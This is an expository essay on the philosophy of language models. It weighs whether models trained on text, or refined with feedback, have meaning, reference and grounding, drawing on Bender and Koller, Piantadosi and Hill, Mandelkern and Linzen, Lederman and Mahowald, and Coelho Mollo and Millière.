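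### How Bender defends it now

Some AI executives have answered that humans are stochastic parrots too, because people also repeat what they hear. In *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, an article from the public radio station WHYY, Bender agrees that people reuse each other's phrases, but says they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate something. This makes her position clear, but it assumes that models lack meaning and intent, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

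Some people compare language models to deafblind people, who learn concepts without sight or hearing, to suggest that a model may not need senses to learn them. In slides for a 2026 lecture, Bender objects that deafblind people have inner lives and relationships, which nobody has shown a language model to have, and that the comparison dehumanises deafblind people. On this view, it matters whether a system has a life among other people in which to use language, as well as whether it has a camera, so adding images to the training data would answer only part of her objection.

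Bender went further in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows a stock answer at random. Her claim is wrong if taken literally, since Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions in SimpleQA correctly and the toy could not have answered any of them. It is more defensible to say that the same process produces a model's true and false statements, and that next-token prediction does not reward truth for its own sake. Such a process can still be right far more often than chance, because much of what people write is true.

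Bender also avoids the term "artificial intelligence", which she argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She classes language models with image and video generators, as machines for generating synthetic media. She thinks that using one name for protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly, when these are separate systems built for separate purposes. That description fits chess programs and protein models, but it fits translation and conversation less well, because one language model can now do both, as well as summarise text and write code.

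In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Margaret Mitchell (2026), who co-wrote the 2021 paper, gives another reason for keeping the phrase. She argues that people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they often conclude that models are intelligent because they produce it. She is right that this doesn't follow, but a bad argument for intelligence doesn't show that models have none. The phrase can therefore be a useful warning even if it doesn't describe models accurately.

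### The charge of bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, make a different accusation in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for what people say when they don't care whether it is true, unlike liars, who want to hide the truth. They argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it, so its false statements are normal products of a process that is indifferent to truth, rather than failures of perception, as the word "hallucination" suggests. They call this soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, so whether ChatGPT qualifies depends on whether it has intentions. Someone who thinks that a model has no communicative intent can accuse it only of soft bullshit.

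Feedback training could make the problem worse, because raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. Someone who says whatever will please his audience fits Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter better than someone who only completes sentences. Reinforcement learning also made GPT-4 less well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

But feedback can also reward truth. InstructGPT invented facts less often than GPT-3, and a program that checks a mathematical answer does not reward it for sounding appealing. The charge therefore fits training that rewards approval much better than feedback training in general. Even the GPT-4 base model, which had learned only to predict text, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so it was not indifferent to truth in every sense.

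### What became of the examples

Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts, it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that no pure language model could solve this problem.

Bender and Koller were wrong about this. DeepSeek's base model could solve some AIME problems before any feedback training, and did so far more often than guessing would. It may have seen some of those problems, and it certainly saw a lot of worked mathematics. But worked mathematics is still text, and they had claimed that the amount of text doesn't matter. Base models still make simple mistakes, such as the addition error in the problem about the town's residents.

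The Java prediction is harder to judge, because real code comes with tests, comments and tutorials that show what programs print. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved with random rewards, often wrote a program and then predicted its output, since it could not run it. Bender and Koller had already conceded that GitHub contains tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a model could conceivably learn Java's meaning from them. They added that its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret tests. Developers don't do this when they train a network to predict the next token, so if the network uses the tests, it has learned to do so from the text.

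Today's assistants have no trouble giving sensible advice about the bear. The web is full of such advice, whereas O had read only two people's messages, so the octopus is a poor model of a system trained on the web. One could still argue that a new enough emergency would make an assistant fail. Bender and Koller expected O's use of language to diverge from a person's "eventually", but did not specify when or on what test, so this part of their prediction is difficult to refute.

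In 2020, researchers were training translation systems on separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences to learn from. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that it could instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reply is consistent, but someone who can give it after every success is no longer predicting what models can't do.

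### What assertions can teach

The tests in computer code suggest a more general reply. A programmer might write `x = 3` and then `assert x == 3`, which stops the program with an error if the two values differ. Programmers write assertions they expect to be true, so the code contains reliable information about which expressions have the same value. Similarly, in ordinary language, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" indicates that two descriptions refer to the same animal, and people are somewhat more likely to write it when it is true.

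Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could get out of assertions alone. They imagined an ideal learner that can ask whether any two expressions, $e$ and $e'$, have the same value in a given context, $\kappa$. After a finite number of questions, the learner has to assign each expression a representation, $\mu(e)$. A separate procedure, $\delta$, which can't ask any questions, then compares two representations. The learner succeeds if this procedure always gives the correct verdict:

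$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa)$$

The double brackets stand for the value of an expression in a context. The learner only has to find out which expressions have the same value, not what the values are.

Their first theorem shows that the learner can always succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic without variables. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one has the same value as the expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the order as the expression's representation. Both "2+2" and "1+3" match "4" first, so they get the same representation.

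The second theorem applies to languages in which an expression's value can change with its context, as variables and pronouns do. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of programs, each with a visible number, $n$, and a hidden constant, $M$, which may be infinite. A function in the program returns "True" if $n < M$. Suppose the learner has asked about every $n$ up to 1,000 and got "True" each time. $M$ could be infinite, in which case the function always returns "True", or it could be 1,001, in which case the function returns "False" from $n = 1{,}001$ onwards. However many questions the learner asks, some finite value of $M$ fits the answers as well as infinity does. So no learner can succeed for every program in the family.

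Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions don't always carry enough information to reproduce a language's meaning, which supports Bender and Koller. They say their proofs don't cover natural languages, which they expect to be harder still. But the second theorem depends on a very strict standard, under which one wrong verdict about a single $n$ counts as failure. If $n$ can't exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs with about 20 questions, each halving the range of possible values.

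A learner that could run the programs and see their output would get the same "True" and "False" answers, so it couldn't rule out an infinite $M$ either unless it could look at $M$ directly. The programs therefore show a limit on learning from any finite number of examples more than a weakness specific to text. The first theorem, by contrast, is idealised in the learner's favour. Its learner can ask about any two expressions, while a real model must learn from the assertions that people happened to write, some of which are false.

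### Whether the definition decides the matter

Many critics of the argument think its conclusion depends entirely on its definition of meaning. If meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, and the training data contain only language, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Merrill and colleagues agree that, under such a definition, a system trained on text can't understand meaning in any direct sense. They treat whether the system could emulate understanding as a separate question, which they try to make precise.

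Bender and Koller anticipated the objection and replied that they had chosen the most general definition they could, and that any definition without a link to the world would leave out what language is for. This is reasonable, since most people would hesitate to say that someone who can't tell milk from water knows what "milk" means. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and four colleagues were more cautious. They found it far from obvious that models of this kind could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

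The definition also combines conventional meaning with a speaker's intent, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates. If a real parrot squawks "milk", the bird isn't asking for any, but the word still means milk in English. Similarly, a model without intentions wouldn't mean anything by its sentences, but it might still have learned what those sentences mean in English. The absence of intentions doesn't rule that out, so Bender and Koller have to rely on their claim that text reveals too little about conventional meanings, which is partly a factual claim about text.

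### Several claims under one name

In *Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on how the phrase has spread, Bender (2026) recalls that she began following its use on social media out of linguistic interest. Someone who calls a model a stochastic parrot may now be making any of several claims, which need different kinds of answers.

| Claim | What bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model works like a table of word frequencies | How the network is built: this was true of n-gram models but is false of current ones |
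| It can't take in anything new after training | Whether new information in the input changes its answers: it does, although the weights stay the same |
| Nothing inside it tracks what a text is about | Experiments that examine and alter its internal states |
| Its skills disappear on unfamiliar problems | Tests on problems that were not in its training data |
| It has no goals or intentions | Partly its behaviour, partly what counts as a goal |
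| Nobody is accountable for what it writes | Laws and customs |
| It lacks consciousness, or something else that minds need | No test of performance |

Evidence can refute the first four claims, and has already refuted the first two. It can't settle the last two, because critics could still hold them even if a model did everything a person does with language. People who disagree about almost every claim in the table can use the same phrase, and someone who loses the argument over one claim can move to another without noticing. In *polly wants a better argument*, segyges calls the paper's core claim either irrelevant or completely wrong, and complains that it hinders work on the harms the paper was written about. "Completely wrong" is too harsh, since several of the claims remain open.

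Another common reply is that the phrase is out of date. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) argues that the phrase described models trained only to predict the next token, and that today's products are nothing like them. The 2021 paper did define a language model as a system trained to predict strings, so its label doesn't automatically apply to a system with further training. But in the paper's footnote on guided output, Bender and colleagues considered systems that do more than continue a text, and they didn't think guidance would turn output into communication.

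However, their test of accountability can give a different result even when the model's weights haven't changed. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund, and a court orders the airline to pay. The airline is now accountable for what the chatbot writes, so by this test the promise looks more like real communication than it did before the ruling. Accountability is a good reason to care who runs a chatbot and what they owe its users, but it doesn't show what the network has learned.

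## The case that language models acquire meaning from text alone

There are two arguments that a language model can get meaning from text. According to one, a word's meaning lies mostly in its connections to other words, and text contains many of these connections. According to the other, words do need a link to the world, but the words in the training text already have one and can pass it on. Both arguments apply to base models, which have not yet been trained on feedback.

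### A word's place among other words

"You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" wrote the British linguist J. R. Firth in 1957. Distributional semantics turns this remark into a method. It counts how often other words occur near a given word, treats the counts as a vector and compares the vectors. Here are some invented counts:

| Word | near "drink" | near "pour" | near "sour" | near "tie" |
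|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| juice | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| rope | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

For milk and juice, the top of the fraction is 95 and each square root is $\sqrt{98}$, so the similarity is 0.97. For milk and rope, it is 0.06. The method puts milk close to juice although nobody has supplied a description of either. Durt points out in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that the method uses "context" in a narrow sense, which covers only the surrounding text, or "co-text" as he calls it, and leaves out the situation in which people use the words.

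Two words can occur in similar contexts and still differ in meaning, as "hot" and "cold" do. They differ in what follows from them. If the soup is hot, it isn't cold, and you should wait before eating it. According to conceptual-role semantics, which the philosopher Ned Block set out in 1986, a concept's meaning depends on what leads a thinker to apply it, what the thinker concludes from it and how it guides action. For example, someone who knows how to use "and" will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer both A and B from "A and B". They don't need to have encountered an object that "and" refers to.

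Piantadosi and Hill base their defence of language models on this theory. Their argument has three premises: the meaning of most concepts lies mainly in their relations to other concepts, text contains information about those relations because people used their concepts to write it, and networks trained on the text recover many of these relations. If all three are true, a model has part of what a person has when they understand a word.

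To support the first premise, they list words that are meaningful without a referent. Nobody can point to justice or wit. There has never been a King of San Francisco, but people can still reason that he would live in the Presidio. Even when ordinary words have referents, we have never encountered most of them. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only as an online record. It is a stamp, roughly, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp depends on the concept of payment. Similarly, people can use the equation $f = ma$ without being able to say what mass ultimately is.

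To support the second premise, Piantadosi and Hill compare text to measurements of the moon's movement. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from these measurements because gravity produced the movement. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a 1980 result from physics, that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structure, had no zinc ions in its training data but often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. These comparisons show that a learner can sometimes recover a lot from a very limited record. Whether text is such a record is a separate question, which Piantadosi and Hill regard as empirical.

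Proponents think the evidence so far partly supports the claim that language models acquire meaning from text alone. Researchers have aligned word vectors from separate texts in two languages and used them to translate words without a dictionary. A model trained only on text can also recover much of how colours relate to one another, such as which ones are similar.

### A pattern that fits more than one world

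The usual objection is that the same pattern of relations can hold among entirely different things, so the pattern alone doesn't settle which of them it is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise this objection even for the word "and" in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. A table that gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, describes "and" if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It also describes an electrical circuit in which current flows only when two switches are both on. If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the same table describes "or", because "A or B" is false only when A and B are both false.

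One reply is that each additional relation rules out some of the alternatives. Suppose a learner has labels for twelve hues evenly spaced around a colour wheel, but knows only which labels are neighbours. It can match labels to hues in 24 ways, since it can turn the wheel to any of twelve positions and also flip it. If someone tells it which hue one label stands for, two ways remain, and a second example usually leaves one. Piantadosi and Hill report that large models needed only a few such examples to match their colour words to real colours, which suggests that the models already had the relations right.

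But this reply assumes that the labels are for colours. The twelve notes of an octave also form a circle in which each has two neighbours, so the learner's pattern would fit them equally well. In a real language, though, colour words are connected to "see" and "paint", and names of notes to "hear" and "sing". Reading the colour words as notes would therefore mean reinterpreting "see" and "paint" too, then the words connected to them, and so on.

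Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. They think that a model trained on it could end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. For that to happen, the changes in meaning would all have to cancel out, so that texts in English* matched ours. If "milk" meant rope and every other word kept its meaning, speakers of English* would write about tying up boats with milk, and the model would learn different weights. A language in which the changes cancel out is possible in principle, but someone who looked only at the pattern of a person's thoughts could assign those thoughts different meanings in the same way. We rule this out for people because they have seen and drunk milk.

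Relations in text can narrow down what words refer to, perhaps a great deal, but something outside those relations has to determine the rest. Piantadosi and Hill make a stronger claim, that the appropriate relationships let you determine the reference. Their broader claim, that models have some important aspects of meaning, doesn't depend on the stronger one.

Millière and Buckner describe further problems. Block himself wondered whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. In his version, a concept's role includes its connections to what a thinker senses and does, but a text model neither senses nor acts in any straightforward way. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly holds that even theories based on inference need some interaction with the world. Another problem is that if a word's meaning depends on the whole network of concepts,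 any change to the network could change every meaning, so perhaps no two people mean the same thing by "milk". Piantadosi and Hill can answer this problem by treating meaning as a matter of degree. For example, when people learned that water is H₂O, they enriched a concept that was already meaningful.

The computer scientist Christopher Manning gives the example of a person who has never seen or heard a shehnai but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning says the word now has some meaning for this person, and concludes that models learn meanings too. Durt objects that the example doesn't explain how anyone could start learning. The definition helps, he says, only because the person already knew what "Indian" and "oboe" mean, unlike Harnad's reader with a dictionary in an unknown language.

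That is true of a single definition. But defenders of conceptual roles think a model adjusts all its words together until their relations fit the text, rather than learning one word first and building on it. The model could then answer many questions about shehnais, including ones nobody had asked before, though it couldn't recognize a shehnai by its sound.

### Reference passed from speaker to speaker

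The second argument comes from the philosophy of names. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against the view, once common among philosophers, that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. The alternative they developed is now standard. In Kripke's simplified picture, someone names a person or thing, other people pick up the name from them, and a chain of use connects later speakers to the original bearer.

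Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the idea with Luke, a student who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence. It says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel.

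Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and says "This is a beech" still says something false, because the word refers to the trees that experts call beeches. He also imagined Twin Earth, where a liquid that looks and tastes like water is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. This example also counts against deriving reference from conceptual roles, since people on both planets draw the same inferences from "water".

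On this argument, what a word refers to depends on its history in a community of speakers, not on whether the user has met the thing or has true beliefs about it. The words in a language model's training text have such histories. If a model that learns from this text continues the community's use of the words, then its word "Peano" refers to Peano. The model doesn't need access to the history, just as Luke didn't. By contrast, if ants crawling through sand happened to trace Luke's sentence, the marks would refer to nobody, because nothing connects them to earlier uses of the name.

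Mandelkern and Linzen defend the first two steps but leave the third open, and say the central question is whether a model belongs to a linguistic community. They also note that Bender and Koller denied a different claim, that a model can learn how words relate to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words have that relation. Both could be right, in which case a model's words would refer to things without the model having any grasp of what those things are.

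They end with a person named Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and lets him reply, and he gradually learns to use it well. When he writes "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he has joined our linguistic community. The case is a good argument that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker support for the claim that language models refer, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and people disagree about whether a model wants or intends anything.

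### Whether the user has to intend it

Kripke's own account includes a condition that models may not meet. A person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If you hear about Napoleon and name your pet aardvark after him, the name doesn't refer to the emperor when you use it for the aardvark.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this intention can't require much, because children refer to things without thinking about reference or linguistic communities. A speaker may need only an implicit tendency to follow the community's use, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have one. Millière and Buckner describe more recent proposals that require even less. Koch argued in 2025 that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build models to reproduce existing patterns of use. Pepp dropped the requirement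 that same year and allowed that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Borg argued that a model's outputs can have the standard meanings of their words by deferring to the community, even though the model has no intentions of its own.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that this is a mistake and that the outputs of language models mean nothing. They argue that an output has literal meaning only if the system that produced it has the right kind of intentions, and that language models don't have them.

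In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, a woman called Sita mistakes something in a window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners can all see this and assume she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that Sita has said something false, so her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, decides what "bat" means. They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so they think a speaker needs at least an implicit intention to follow the conventions of one of them.

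The Sita example is convincing, but their argument that models lack such intentions is weaker. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but attention then updates it with information from words such as "cave" or "cricket", so the vectors in later layers can differ. They also say that models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish", and that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. This is the redescription fallacy, which treats the training objective as a description of what the network does. They define implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour. Researchers can look for such connections, so the second premise may be a question for experiments.

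Two other replies to Mandelkern and Linzen question the theory of reference itself. Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) draws on research into contrastive explanation, or why one thing happened rather than another. An extra year of experience may explain why Anna got a job rather than Ben, but it doesn't explain everything that made her employable. Similarly, the history of the word "water" may explain why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ without fully explaining why it refers at all. Ostertag concludes that a term's history doesn't generally ground its reference, so we can't infer that a model's words refer just because it learned them from text in which they do.

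Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply as internalists, who think that meaning depends on what is in a speaker's mind. Internalists can accept that a chain of use connects the name "Peano" to a person and still ask how much of language this covers. Words like "although" and "perhaps" don't name anything that a chain could connect them to. Even if a model inherited the reference of every name in its training text, we would still need to explain what its whole sentences mean.

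### Libraries, librarians and Marion Starlight

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others have compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but, unlike a librarian, can't make claims of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism and try to work out what it implies for meaning.

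Lederman and Mahowald begin with the example of a page from a biography of Shakespeare that falls into a malfunctioning photocopier. The copies still refer to Shakespeare because the process connects them to what the biographer wrote, so they have meaning, though it is derivative. A program that picks single words from a text at random also copies each word, so its "Shakespeare" refers to the poet too. But if it produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck, Lederman and Mahowald deny that the sentence as a whole means anything, because the program picked each word separately.

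A third program swaps a different name into an existing sentence. It may produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, since the program preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve a more general feature, which they call intelligibility. Models trained on sensible text mostly produce sensible text, whereas they would surely produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. A new sentence can therefore get its meaning from human writing, even though nobody wrote it before and the model has no beliefs or intentions.

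Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical features that go along with intelligibility. English* is meant to show this, since a model's output would stay the same if meanings changed but the statistics did not. But a photocopier would also print the same shapes if the page were in English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful. They therefore need another reason to treat models differently. The better reason they give is that a photocopier leaves the text as its author intended it, while a model produces sentences that no author intended.

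Lederman and Mahowald themselves see a bigger problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model could not have inherited the reference from earlier use. The problem is harder in a second task, where the model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names, because the things it names are also new. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this and ask what would follow.

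A defender of the library view could look for human intentions somewhere else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- *Feedback training.* They expect that models without it could also do the task, and think that those models' outputs would be just as meaningful.
- *The developers.* A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But if two teams built the same model for different purposes, it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text.
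- *The user who wrote the prompt.* A program could generate the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* They find this the most promising option, but it has trouble explaining why the same words would be meaningless if the wind had written them in sand.

They then consider that the model might be a librarian after all. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them gives a good explanation of its behaviour. "The model intends 'Marion Starlight' to stand for Robespierre" is a short explanation, and it predicts how the model would answer further questions about her. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions, but they don't claim that interpretationism is true. The increase in confidence may be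 small. Suppose you give interpretationism a probability of 30%, and the naming tasks would raise your confidence in a model's intentions from 40% to 70% if it were true, but wouldn't change it otherwise. Your overall confidence should rise by $0.3 \times (0.7 - 0.4) = 0.09$, or 9 percentage points.

In the naming task, a researcher could also stop the model after it writes "Marion Starlight" and have it continue from that point fifty times. If nearly all the continuations describe Robespierre, something inside the model had probably already determined who the name referred to. If they describe thirty different people, the name referred to no particular person when the model wrote it, and the later sentences gave it whatever reference it has.

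### What tests could decide

Suppose a model trained only on text answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal." The four accounts conflict on this answer, and different findings would count against each.

| Account | Does "bat" mean anything here? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Piantadosi and Hill | Yes, as far as the model's internal relations match a person's | Those relations are missing, or have no effect on the output |
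| Mandelkern and Linzen | It refers to bats if the model belongs to our linguistic community | The model lacks even the minimal intention that membership may require |
| Lederman and Mahowald, on the library view | Yes, because human writing gave it its meaning | Models also produce sensible text after training on gibberish |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, readers only treat it as meaningful | Internal states that track the animal and guide the choice of words |

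The argument from conceptual roles is the easiest to test. Someone could tell a model that a country has replaced its postage stamps with scents, which sorting machines detect, and ask what might delay the post. A model that has the concept should mention strong smells near the letters, and do equally well on many other invented cases. If its conclusions changed whenever someone reworded the question, it would probably have learned how people talk about stamps without learning how stamps relate to payment and delivery. Researchers would also have to look inside the network, because Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in the relations between internal states. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute a similar position on grounding to Ellie Pavlick, who argued in 2023 that the question should be settled by studying a model's representations rather than by thought experiments alone.

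Mistakes about facts hardly affect the argument from inheritance, since Luke referred to Peano despite being wrong about him. Names that many people share test it better. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that, because a model has only one vector for "Muhammad", the name might refer to a famous boxer even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score. This worry would largely disappear if researchers found that the model's states for the two men differed and that this difference guided what it wrote about each. If the states were not distinct, it would be hard to say which man's history the name had inherited.

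No experiment can decide whether meaning requires reference, or whether a sentence needs an intention behind it to mean anything. Mandelkern and Linzen write that nearly everyone agrees that meaning requires reference, but Piantadosi and Hill deny it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, observes that most people in this debate agree about what models do and differ over what their theories of meaning require. He adds that strict theories of intention also exclude some ordinary speech. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without intending the listener to recognise an intention.

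The accounts can also be combined. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts sixteen possible positions, of which he has seen people defend only five. He argues for another, that models have both inferential and referential meaning, with or without feedback training. The combination is attractive because conceptual roles could explain how a model uses the word "milk" well, and the word's history could explain why it refers to milk and not something else with the same role. But someone who thinks that a word means nothing without an intention behind it will reject both accounts.

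Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why outputs they consider meaningless are so useful. They say that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text and so give it "ersatz meaning". For example, we take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. People do this very readily, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call it linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

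This explains why a model's answers seem meaningful, but not why they are so often true once we have interpreted them. If we interpreted marks in the sand as generously, we would learn nothing about bats. A model's answers are informative because it learned from text by people who knew about bats and mostly wrote the truth. Lederman and Mahowald would say that this connection makes the answers meaningful, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it only makes them useful.

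## The case that feedback links a model's words to the world

A base model learns from text by people who know about the world, but its training objective only requires it to match the text. Feedback training adds another standard, because a rater can reject a sentence that is likely as text but false. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this difference affects what a model's internal states are about, and not only how the model behaves towards its users. They first posted the paper in April 2023 and published the final version in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026.

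### What the frog's detector is about

The argument relies on teleosemantics, a theory of how a physical state can be about something without anyone interpreting it. In the standard example, certain cells in a frog's visual system become active when a small dark thing moves past, and the frog snaps at it. Most people would say the activity signals a fly.

A correlation between the cells and flies can't fully explain why the cells are about flies. Every effect correlates with its cause, as smoke does with fire, so if correlation were enough, nearly everything would be about something. Correlation alone also can't explain how the frog could make a mistake. When an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog, the cells respond to the pellet too. If the cells were about whatever sets them off, they would be about both flies and pellets, and the frog would have made no error.

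Teleosemantics also considers the history of such cells. Earlier frogs that had them caught flies, survived and passed the cells on. The cells therefore have the function of signalling flies. Hearts have the function of pumping blood in the same sense, since hearts exist today because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. When the cells respond to a pellet, they fail at their function and so misrepresent the pellet as a fly. Learning can also select states within one animal's lifetime.

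Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions from this theory. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and selection must have favoured the state because it carried that information. The system must also use the information to guide what it does.

Philosophers disagree about what the frog's cells represent. Ruth Millikan thinks they represent food, because food made snapping worthwhile. Karen Neander thinks they represent a small, dark, moving thing, because that is what the cells respond to. In a pond the two nearly always occur together, so the frog's history fits both answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand complete precision here. They may be right about frogs, but a similar ambiguity causes more trouble when people do the selecting.

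### Five kinds of grounding

The word "milk" can illustrate the five senses of "grounding" that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "milk" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | milk itself |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, tastes and movements, such as pouring |
| Relational | other words, such as "cow" and "sour" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation takes "milk" to mean |
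| Epistemic | entries about milk in a store of facts |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" settles on referential grounding by elimination. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which leaves open what connects the second one to the world. Harnad's solution, which ties symbols to sensory representations, has the same problem. A stored image of milk is another pattern in the system, and something has to make it an image of milk rather than of white paint. The paper allows an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. Piantadosi and Hill would extend that exception to much of the vocabulary, so the elimination won't persuade anyone who shares their view.

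Surprisingly, cameras and robot bodies don't by themselves link a model's words to the world. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match images with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave its states any function beyond the matching. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps that a robot carries out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to the robot didn't make its states represent anything more than they did before.

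### From a rater's choice to an internal state

The first condition is the easier one for language models to meet, because text carries information about the things its writers have dealt with. This connection to the world is indirect, but people can also talk about things they have never been near, such as enriched uranium.

Selection is harder to establish, because pretraining selects for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call token prediction a model's proximate function. They ask whether training can also give the model an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens. Their main argument is that training on preferences gives a model such a function whenever raters reward factual accuracy.

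Suppose raters prefer "The Danube" to "The Rhine" as an answer to "Which river runs through Vienna?", but prefer "The Rhine" when the question is about Cologne. Imagine that three internal states affect the model's choice, each with a value of 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Under the loss used in direct preference optimisation, a state gains influence if it is more active for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, and loses influence if it is less active. With $\beta = 1$ and a step size of 1, the influences change as follows.

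| Internal state | After Vienna | After Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| active if the river runs through the city | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| active for any river | 0 | 0 |
| active for the Rhine | −0.5 | 0 |

Only the first state has gained influence across the two comparisons. It now makes the true answer more likely for both cities. It would do the same for Paris and the Seine, which no rater has judged, if it also responds correctly there. Real training adjusts billions of weights and can create or alter such states as well as strengthen them, but the principle is the same. The state gained influence because it separated true answers from false ones, so on this theory that is its function. If it later becomes active for "The Rhine runs through Vienna", it misrepresents Vienna.

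So a model can be wrong often and still have grounded states, as long as its errors count as errors by a standard outside the text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that the same process can turn a model's states into beliefs. A base model may represent the world but have no beliefs, because none of its states has truth as its standard of correctness. Feedback that rewards truthfulness can supply that standard.

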